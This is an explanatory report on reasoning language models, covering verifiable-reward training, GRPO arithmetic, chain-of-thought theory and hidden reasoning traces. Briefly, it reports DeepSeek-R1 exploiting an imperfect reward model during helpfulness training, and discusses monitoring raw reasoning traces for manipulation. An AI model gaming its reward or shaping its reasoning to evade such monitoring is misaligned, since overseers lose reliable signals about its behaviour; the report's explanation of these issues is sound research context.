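# Reasoning language models: how they differ from chat models, how they are tested, and what their written reasoning shows

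## What a reasoning model is

A reasoning language model, or reasoning model, is a language model trained to work through a problem at length in writing before answering. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models do much better than earlier chatbots at mathematics, programming and science questions, but they take longer to respond and cost more to run. By late 2026 the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default, and users can no longer switch the reasoning off on several of them.

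### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, counts a million tokens as about 1,500 A4 pages, or some 670 tokens a page. The model uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. It then runs the model again on the longer text, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

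Multiplying the probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The first and largest stage of training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to increase this product on an enormous collection of existing text. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because web pages contain both patterns.

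Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in two steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same next-token training on example requests paired with good responses. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, each response is given a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more probable. For a chat model, the reward comes from human preferences. People compare responses and mark the better one, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices and scores new responses in place of people.

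Reasoning models differ from chat models mostly in the source of their training reward. Lambert compares two requests in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The first is to explain opportunity cost. No correct answer exists to check the response against, so scoring it means judging its clarity, completeness and helpfulness. The second is to add up all the primes below 20. A short program can extract the final number from the response, compare it with 77, and return a reward of 1 or 0. This is called a verifiable reward, and it does not depend on how the model reached its answer. Reasoning models get a lot of this training in addition to preference training, which developers still use heavily.

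### Where the definition draws the line

Under the definition used here, a reasoning model must meet both a training condition and a behaviour condition. Many chat models write out their steps when a user asks. These steps are a chain of thought, but the model is still a chat model because the user's prompt produced them. Training with rewards for correct answers is also not enough on its own. Tülu 3, the 2024 project that named verifiable rewards, used them in training, but the resulting model was still a chat model that answered directly.

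Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, but other methods can work. Lambert describes distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model on traces written by another reasoning model. Lambert also lists K2-V2, a December 2025 model whose developers gave it three levels of reasoning using only supervised fine-tuning. K2-V2 counts as a reasoning model because its training taught it to reason at length before answering.

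Reasoning models differ little from chat models in architecture. Most models of both kinds are transformers, which pass the tokens so far through a fixed stack of layers in which each position can draw on the positions before it. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training its V3 model, without changing the network's architecture. Some reasoning models from 2025, such as Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2, mix transformer layers with Mamba layers, which carry forward a running state of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. This mixture affects how much computation and memory long text requires, and a chat model could use it too. Designs that loop through their layers several times per token depart further from the standard transformer, and this report covers them in its discussion of reasoning that never appears as text.

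### The same question put to both kinds

Lambert asked DeepSeek's V3 and R1 for a short poem about a goldfish. V3 wrote the poem immediately, but R1 first wrote a reasoning trace, separated from the answer by a pair of markers.

| | DeepSeek V3 (chat model) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | None | Opens "Okay, the user wants a short poem about a goldfish"; collects images ("gilded bowl", "crystal globe") and verbs ("dart", "glide"); picks a theme, the fish's small world against its sense of freedom; settles on "maybe four stanzas with a rhyme scheme" |
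| Final answer | "Goldfish Dreams", eight lines, beginning "In a bowl of glass so clear and round" | "Gilded Dreams in Liquid Glass", fourteen lines in four stanzas, beginning "A gilded bowl, a crystal globe" |

The poem uses much of the material in the trace, including both bowls and both verbs. Whether it is better is a matter of taste, and fourteen lines is arguably long for a short poem. The difference is easier to judge on problems with a right answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, compared it with the company's chat model GPT-4o. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, o1 scored 94.8% and GPT-4o 60.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1 scored 77.3% and GPT-4o 50.6%. The gap was smaller on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that relies more on knowledge, where o1 scored 90.8% and GPT-4o 88.0%. Human raters comparing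 anonymous responses preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

These gains come with longer outputs. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the reasoning for a single response can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, or from about half a page to a long chapter at 670 tokens per page. At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that the chat model GPT-4.1 produced 7 million tokens across seven benchmarks, while the reasoning model o4-mini, at its high setting, produced 72 million. The median time to a complete response was 4.7 seconds for GPT-4.1 and over 40 seconds for o4-mini.

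Reasoning models cost more to test because they produce more tokens, though the average costs exaggerate the difference a little. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models and about $2,400 testing more than 80 others, or roughly $430 per model compared with $30. The larger group presumably includes many small, cheap models. Testing GPT-4o cost $109, while testing o3-mini at high effort cost $345, about three times as much.

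| | Chat model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| What training rewards | Responses people prefer | Responses people prefer, and answers that pass a check |
| Typical output | The answer, often a page or less | A trace of hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens, then the answer |
| Delay (2025 example) | About 5 seconds | Over 40 seconds |
| Cost of a test suite (2025 example) | $109 (GPT-4o) | $345 (o3-mini, high effort) |
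| Where it does well | Fact lookup, classification, casual conversation, some writing | Mathematics, code, science, tasks with many dependent steps |

Each of these comparisons uses two different models, so other differences between them can affect the results. A cleaner test runs the same model with and without reasoning. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, DeepLearning.AI's review of 2025, reports such a comparison for Google's Gemini 3 Flash on Artificial Analysis's combined index. The model scored 71 with reasoning and 55 without, but it used about 22 times as many tokens when reasoning (160 million against 7.4 million).

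### Why users see a summary

Anyone who runs R1 can read its full reasoning trace because DeepSeek published the model's weights. The leading commercial models do not give users this access. When OpenAI launched o1, it decided to withhold the raw chain of thought and show a model-written summary instead. Its main stated reason was that it wanted to monitor the trace for signs of, for example, manipulation. Such monitoring is useful only if nobody has trained the trace to look acceptable, so OpenAI would not train it to meet standards of policy or taste, and would then not want to show customers the unpolished text. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

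Hiding the traces has a commercial motive, since a rival could train its own model on them. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, confirms that this played a part, but he calls preventing distillation a secondary reason and says that protecting the trace from "supervision pressure" always had priority. Outsiders cannot check which reason mattered more, since the choice would look the same either way. By contrast, the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss are public, so any developer can read its raw reasoning, though OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show it to end users.

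Anthropic's practice is similar. *Thinking*, its developer documentation, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought and that a separate model writes the summary. In one example, the problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary tersely lists the steps of Euclid's algorithm (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, 147 = 7 × 21 + 0) and gives the answer, 21. The response that follows is a tidier, formatted explanation. Newer Claude models return even the summary only if the developer requests it, and some of them may refuse a prompt that tries to get them to reveal their reasoning in the answer.

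Google, OpenAI and Anthropic charge customers for the full hidden trace, not for the summary. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison complained in 2024 that buyers are billed for tokens they never get to see. Hiding the trace also affects research, because anyone who studies a commercial model's reasoning from its public output is usually studying a second model's paraphrase.

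### From a prompting trick to a kind of model

The idea of having a language model write intermediate steps is older than reasoning models. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, traces it to the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who had models write out intermediate computations, chiefly for tasks about computer programs. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), then showed that changing the prompt alone could improve a model's results. A prompt with examples ordinarily contains questions and answers, and they inserted worked steps between the two. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans, and the prompt works through the steps from the starting 5 balls before giving the answer. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, set a new record on the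 GSM8K collection of school word problems and beat a version of GPT-3 specially trained for them. Other researchers soon found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt also helped.

Nothing in PaLM had changed, though. The steps were already within its reach and the prompt brought them out. In the same year Zelikman and colleagues put the steps into training, with *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Their procedure is a loop:

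1. From a few worked examples, the model writes reasoning and an answer for many problems.
2. Where the answer is wrong, the model sees the correct one and writes reasoning that leads to it.
3. Fine-tuning uses the reasoning that reached a right answer, from both steps, and the loop starts again.

The loop works only if the model can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2 was too weak to start it, even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions also caused trouble, because bad reasoning can get through when the model guesses the right answer.

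*STaR* already had the central element of later training, keeping whatever led to a correct answer, but it lacked scale. Pachocki writes that OpenAI became confident in mid-2023 that the approach would scale, when a project named "RLSlow" gave its first results. His essay gives no figures, so the date rests on his memory three years later, but it is consistent with o1 appearing a little over a year after those results.

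OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, while GPT-4o scored 12%. More important for later work, o1's accuracy rose steadily with both more reinforcement learning and more computation per question. In the lecture *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Brown (2026) explains that computation per question mattered because developers had hardly begun to spend money on it. Training budgets had grown fast for years, but a ChatGPT query without reasoning still cost less than a penny.

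DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025 with open weights and a description of its training, which relied on rewards for checked answers. This let others use the same approach. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025.

### When every flagship reasons

At first, users chose between a chat model and a separate reasoning model, such as GPT-4o or o1, and V3 or R1. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models of May 2025 let users turn reasoning on or off, and by 2026 a single model normally handled both, with an adjustable effort level. *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed* describes the August 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which offers effort levels of none, low, high and max, with high as the default.

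The default setting for reasoning has also changed. In Anthropic's list of models, nearly all those up to Claude Opus 4.8 answer without reasoning unless a developer turns it on. From Claude 5 onward, reasoning is on by default. It cannot be turned off in Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, but it can be in the smaller Haiku 5.5, except at the highest effort levels. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol likewise do not accept the setting "none". Google does not let developers turn reasoning off in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and warns that the "minimal" setting on its lighter models does not guarantee that reasoning is off. Gemini 3 Flash is one of those lighter models, so its score of 55 "without reasoning" may include a little reasoning.

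A model may answer without a trace even when reasoning is on. Claude's current mode lets the model skip the trace when a request is simple. Google gives "Where was DeepMind founded?" as an example of a question that doesn't need one. OpenAI recommends the reasoning setting "none", on models that still accept it, for voice applications, quick lookup and classification.

Base models are not reasoning models, since they have had no training after pretraining. Neither are the chat models released before reasoning models appeared, nor the last few released alongside them, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. A small new model trained only on examples of direct answers and on human preferences would not be one either.

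On current leaderboards, "non-reasoning" usually means a reasoning model with its trace switched off. Such a model's weights still reflect its reasoning training, so it is a poor stand-in for a model that never had that training. Artificial Analysis lists the same model once per setting, for example as "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (Non-reasoning)" and "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (High)". Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, non-reasoning entries are limited to 16,384 output tokens and always choose the most probable token, while reasoning entries sample with some randomness and can produce as many tokens as the developer allows.

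## Why writing steps helps a language model

A transformer produces each token with one run through its stack of layers, called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed (28 in Qwen-2.5-7B, 64 in Qwen-2.5-32B), so the model does the same amount of sequential computation for every token, however hard the question is. Within a pass, a layer can use results from the layer below it but not from the layers above. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the whole calculation has to fit into the stack. A longer prompt doesn't help, because it adds positions that are processed in parallel but no layers.

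Writing a token gets around this limit. The next pass takes the new token in at the bottom layer, so a result that needed the whole stack becomes a starting point, with all the layers available again. (Designs with recurrent depth get extra sequential work by repeating layers instead.)

To answer "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" directly, a model has to find the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then his mother in one pass. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models reason internally, describes work by Biran and colleagues on such two-step questions. Early layers find the intermediate answer, such as the singer, and later layers use it. Many wrong answers arise because the model finds the intermediate answer too late. Biran and colleagues copied the late result back into an early layer and resumed the computation from there. *Reading Between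 the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that this corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Writing down "Stevie Wonder" before answering has much the same effect.

### Ten swaps under three cups

Suppose a ball starts under the left of three cups, and someone then swaps two cups at a time, ten times. A model that writes steps can note the ball's position after every swap:

| Swap | Cups swapped | Ball is now |
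|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, middle | middle |
| 2 | middle, right | right |
| 3 | left, middle | right |
| 4 | left, right | left |
| 5 | middle, right | left |
| 6 | left, middle | middle |
| 7 | left, right | middle |
| 8 | middle, right | right |
| 9 | left, right | left |
| 10 | left, middle | middle |

Each line depends only on the previous position and one swap, so the model can easily compute it in one pass. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", parts of the attention mechanism that look up the latest written result and carry it into the next step.

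In a single pass, the model has to work out "middle" from the list of swaps within its layers. Following the swaps in order would take ten steps, but merging neighbouring swaps is quicker. Swaps 1 and 2 together move a ball from left to right, from middle to left and from right to middle, and the model can work this out without knowing where the ball is. It could merge all five pairs at once, then keep merging the results in pairs until one combined move remains after four rounds. Here the first four swaps cancel out, the next four take the ball from left to right, and the last two take it from right to middle. A thousand swaps would need ten rounds. Because the number of layers is fixed, this method fails on long enough lists, while writing down each position works for as many swaps as the model's context can hold.

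Trained models fail much sooner than this suggests. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, ran nearly the same test on older models, with three people swapping an apple, a banana and nothing. After ten swaps, Llama 3 70B was right 24% of the time when answering directly, which on 50 sequences is no better than guessing, and 62% of the time with written steps. GPT-4o was always right in both conditions. But its responses grew longer with the number of swaps even when nobody had asked for steps, so it was probably writing its working anyway. (Measured gains depend on whether the tester requests a direct answer or forces one, as Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found.)

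Where the steps go also matters. In *Statler* (2023), GPT-3 did best at the cup game when it wrote the state after each swap, and worse when it read all the swaps first and reasoned afterwards. The gap widened with more swaps.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) provides a cleaner test, in which a model must give the final arrangement of four lettered boxes after 2 to 24 swaps. A random guess is right one time in 24, or about 4%. When Qwen3-14B answered directly, it solved 58% of problems with two swaps but only 4% of those with four or more. With the arrangement written out after each swap, it solved practically all problems at every length. None of the models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion weights, did better than chance on four swaps without writing steps.

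### What the theorems prove and assume

Theoretical work shows that a transformer that answers immediately can do many computations in parallel, but can't carry out arbitrarily long chains of steps where each step depends on the one before. If it can write enough tokens first, it can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time.

The formal version uses $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input length $n$ grows and their number of gates grows at most polynomially in $n$. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, each with any number of inputs. A transformer without intermediate tokens can solve only problems in this class. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sketches the proof. A small circuit can simulate each part of a layer, using majority gates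 for attention's averaging, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits keeps the depth constant.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what written tokens add. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can decide after writing $t(n)$ tokens, and $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ the set that a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, can decide in about $t(n)$ steps. Then

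$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2)$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. For the left side, the transformer writes one token per step of the Turing machine, recording what the machine wrote on its tape and which way it moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the moves to find the current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up the symbol it wrote. The right side holds because each new token requires a look back over all the text so far, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the length.

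| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About $n$ | At least everything a finite-state machine can, including swaps among any fixed number of cups |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly $\mathsf{P}$, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

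These results assume that numbers inside the model have about $\log n$ bits of precision, enough to store a position in the text. The proofs of what transformers *can* do also idealise the architecture. They assume that attention spreads equally over the best-matching positions, that a position can look at earlier positions but not at itself, and that each layer can normalise a chosen part of its input instead of all of it. The limits on what transformers can do hold with or without these changes. It is also an assumption that $\mathsf{P}$ is larger than $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Nearly everyone in the field believes it, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open in August 2026.

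Three cups are an easy case under this theory. Rearrangements of up to four objects form a "solvable group", a mathematical structure that lets a circuit of constant depth track any number of swaps. Tracking five objects is the standard hard case, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes it as widely conjectured to lie outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. So the theorems don't explain why Xin's models failed at four swaps of four boxes, since that problem has a shallow solution that the models had not learned in training.

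Theorems about what transformers can do show that suitable weights exist, but training may never reach those weights. Impossibility theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they may not tell us anything about inputs of realistic size. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates that one related impossibility theorem would start to apply to Qwen-2.5-7B only for prompts of more than about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens.

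Experiments can measure the practical limit. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to track five objects, giving them the correct running result at every position during training. In one pass, models with 2, 4 and 8 layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 steps, so doubling the layers roughly quadrupled the number of steps. Models that wrote every intermediate result were always right, even on the longest inputs, which had 128 steps. Models trained to write only some of the intermediate results did no better than guessing. Depth alone probably doesn't explain that failure, since a four-layer model could follow about 30 steps in one pass with the right training. On another tracking problem, which a shallow model can in principle solve perfectly, models without written steps reached only 25% accuracy.

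### Which tasks gain

If limited depth is the reason that steps help, the gains should be largest on problems with many dependent steps. Kurtulush's study, from August 2026, tests this on three chat models and five benchmarks. For each combination of model, benchmark and condition it uses 800 answers, except on the coding benchmark HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. In the direct condition, a cap of 32 tokens on most benchmarks left no room for working (64 on MATH, 256 on HumanEval). With written steps, the cap was 2,048. The table gives the change in accuracy from writing steps, in percentage points:

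| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 | +60.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 | +60.5 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 | +3.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| HumanEval (writing Python functions) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 | +1.2 |

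Within the GSM8K benchmark, writing out steps helped Qwen-2.5-32B more on problems that needed more calculation. When it answered directly, the model solved 54% of problems with two or three calculation steps and 18% of those with four to six. With written steps, it solved 95% and 92%. Memorised answers don't seem to explain the improvement, since gains of 60 to 65 points remained on a version of GSM8K with changed names and numbers.

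Kurtulush registered four hypotheses in advance, and two of them failed. One was that direct answers would do at least as well as written steps on MMLU, because the extra text would only add noise. All three models did slightly better with steps. The other was that steps would help most on GSM8K, but its mean gain was indistinguishable from MATH's. The hypothesis that direct answers would collapse on problems with many steps was partly confirmed. The last, that gains rise with the number of dependent steps, held across all the results combined but not for Qwen-2.5-7B alone, because of its drop on HumanEval.

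That drop has no good explanation. The direct condition on HumanEval allowed enough tokens to write a whole function, so the comparison is between writing code immediately and explaining it first. The small gains on MMLU and ARC-Challenge are also weak evidence about depth, because direct accuracy was already between 69% and 95%, which left less room for improvement, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training. The study also grades benchmarks by depth only roughly. It labels GSM8K "P-complete", a term for families of problems whose size can grow without limit, though a GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps. When another language model classified individual problems by the kind of computation they need, it agreed poorly with Kurtulush's labels (a kappa of 0.29, against a target of 0.7).

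Sprague and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than 100 papers, cited by Kurtulush, found that written steps help mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response. But in *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), a study of models that take images as input, written steps lowered average accuracy by 4.6% on locating things in a picture, 3.3% on visual questions that need outside knowledge, and 4.8% on counting objects.

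### Dots in place of steps

A model that writes 2,000 tokens gets both a record of its intermediate results and a lot more computation. Kurtulush's design can't separate these two effects, but they can be separated by using filler tokens, which are dots or other text without useful content placed between the question and the answer. The dots add positions where the model can compute in parallel, but they don't carry any result back to the bottom layer. A transformer with polynomially many dots is therefore still confined to $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

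Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that writing dots in place of reasoning steps can still help a model. Their main task, 3SUM, asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do: 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. The task suits parallel work because the model can add one pair at each dot, then check in the next layer whether a third item completes it. On lists of 12 items, a small transformer scored 100% with dots and 66%, close to chance, without them. On a simpler task based on pairs, it scored 93.6% with dots, 78.7% without, and 95.1% with written steps.

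The model had difficulty learning to use the dots, however. It succeeded only when the training data also contained written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. It did not benefit from training on dots alone, or from added solutions in which each step depended on earlier ones, as steps in human reasoning usually do. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks.

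Larger models have since learned to use filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 chains of small equations, such as "If *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21, what is 3*da* − 79?" Filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. The gain was much smaller, from 21% to 24%, when the model had to recall two facts and add them. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but only when they came after the question. Brauer and colleagues also report Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

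The intermediate numbers, such as 51 and 81, were present in DeepSeek V3's internal activity at the filler positions. An automated method recovered such hidden values 82% to 94% of the time across the tasks and models tested. The values appeared in the same layer order as in a direct answer, but spread over more positions. This fits the theory, because filler gives the model more positions to compute in without adding layers.

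For harder mathematics, the content of the steps accounts for most of the benefit. He et al. let four open reasoning models finish their traces on MATH-500, 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, then replaced each trace with filler and made the model answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, still solved 33% of the problems with filler, more than any of the smaller models, but its accuracy fell about as much as theirs.

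## Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

Written steps help most when they contain the right intermediate results, so developers need a way to train models to write such steps. In the main method, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more probable, so nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer. Developers could also pay people to write solutions for the model to imitate, but that is slow and limits the model to methods that people would use.

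### One training step

Take the earlier problem of adding up the primes below 20. A training step on it goes like this:

1. The model writes several separate responses, say eight, each with a reasoning trace and a final answer. The responses differ because the sampling is random.
2. A program extracts the final answers and compares them with 77. Suppose two responses end in 77, three in 78 (counting 1 as a prime), two in 75 (leaving out 2) and one in 86 (including 9).
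3. The two correct responses get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in the correct responses become more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable.

In practice, each training step covers many problems, and training runs for thousands of steps. The reward applies to the whole response, so training reinforces every token in a correct response equally, including any mistakes the model later corrected. This mostly averages out over many samples, because mistakes are more common in responses with wrong final answers.

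For code, the checker runs tests. Lambert's example is a function for Fibonacci numbers, which has to return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. Passing all three tests earns a reward of 1, though some developers give partial credit. Lambert and the rest of the Tülu 3 team originally planned to call the method reinforcement learning with "ground truth" rewards. The word "verifiable" covers more cases, since many different programs can pass the same tests and there is no single correct one.

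Preference training follows the same cycle, but a reward model gives the score. The reward model is a neural network that sometimes overrates responses, and training then favours those responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened when DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful. DeepSeek had trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that another language model had compared. As R1's training went on, its score from the reward model kept rising while its results on Codeforces programming problems got worse. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. For mathematics, code and logic, it scored responses with fixed rules, which don't have errors of this kind that training could exploit.

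### How GRPO turns scores into updates

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method its researchers had introduced for mathematics in 2024. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group. If $G$ responses to the same problem earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, response $i$ gets an "advantage" of

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

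where std is the standard deviation. With two correct responses out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct response gets $(1-0.25)/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433\approx-0.58$. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a rare success gets a strong push up and a rare failure a strong push down:

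| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | none | – | 0 |

Training then changes the weights to increase a quantity built up from single tokens. Token $t$ of response $i$ contributes

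$$m_{i,t}=\min\Big(A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ A_i\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\Big)$$

GRPO averages these contributions within each response to get $S_i$, averages the results over the group, and subtracts a penalty:

$$S_i=\frac{m_{i,1}+\dots+m_{i,|o_i|}}{|o_i|},\qquad \text{quantity to increase}=\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current model gives to token $t$, divided by the probability that the model gave it when writing the response. The two probabilities differ because developers sample many responses at once, then update the model in several steps as they train on them. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the model had already changed 15 times when training reached the last batch.

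The clip limits how far one set of samples can move the model. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a correct response had a probability of 0.50. Once its probability reaches 0.60, raising it further no longer increases the training objective, so the token stops contributing to the update. For a token in a wrong response that also started at 0.50, this happens when its probability falls to 0.40. A small $\varepsilon$ blocks updates for many tokens, while a large one can make training unstable. In R1's first stage, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, so the clip applied only when a token's probability rose to more than 11 times its starting value.

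The last term, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is an optional penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference copy. In preference training, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that a rule-based checker doesn't need this protection, so they leave the penalty out. This also saves the memory and computation that the reference copy would need. DeepSeek kept a small penalty ($\beta=0.001$) but replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without tying the model to its starting point.

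An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network instead of comparing responses within a group. This network, usually about as large as the model, predicts from a partial response how much reward the whole response will earn. Guo and colleagues argue that this is especially hard for long traces, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. When they compared the methods on MATH with a 16-billion-weight model, PPO at its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did almost as well. So GRPO's main advantage is that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to run. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes GRPO as the model scoring its own attempts, which is misleading because the checker scores them and the group only supplies the average for comparison.

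### Problems that teach nothing

If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean. The problem then contributes no update, even though the model generated eight responses to it.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show how the size of the update depends on the split between right and wrong. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average change to the weights that would make the correct responses more probable, and $\bar s_-$ the same for the wrong ones. Leaving aside the clip, the penalty and the division by length, the update for the example is

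$$\frac{1}{8}\left(2\times1.73\,\bar s_+-6\times0.58\,\bar s_-\right)\approx0.43\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

The multiplier, 0.43, is the group's standard deviation. With $k$ correct responses out of $G$, it is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is largest when half the responses are correct and zero when all or none are.

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the probability that all $G$ responses are correct or all are wrong is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight responses, this is under 1% for a problem that the model solves half the time, but 66% for one that it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B on each. The model would learn nothing from 44% of the groups with eight responses per problem, and from 17% with 64. Llama had solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 recorded attempts and 4.0% in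 none. These shares would be different for another model, and they change during training because the model starts to solve more problems on every attempt.

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses "dynamic sampling" to make each update more informative. It samples more problems than it needs, discards those whose responses are all right or all wrong, and fills the batch with the rest. As a result, the model has to write many responses that training never uses.

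Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, as *STaR* did in 2022. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, the American mathematics exam. As their responses got longer, these small models tended to repeat themselves. Earlier training on mathematics also matters. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already seen a great deal of mathematics, for 27 hours on eight GPUs, and it scored 43.3% on AIME. Llama-3.2-3B barely improved under the same kind of training until they gave it extra pretraining on mathematical text.

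### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of this method on its own is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek released alongside R1. DeepSeek started from V3's base model and skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human examples would restrict what the model tried. A short prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer, with markers around each. Training gave equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for using the markers, but none for the content of the reasoning.

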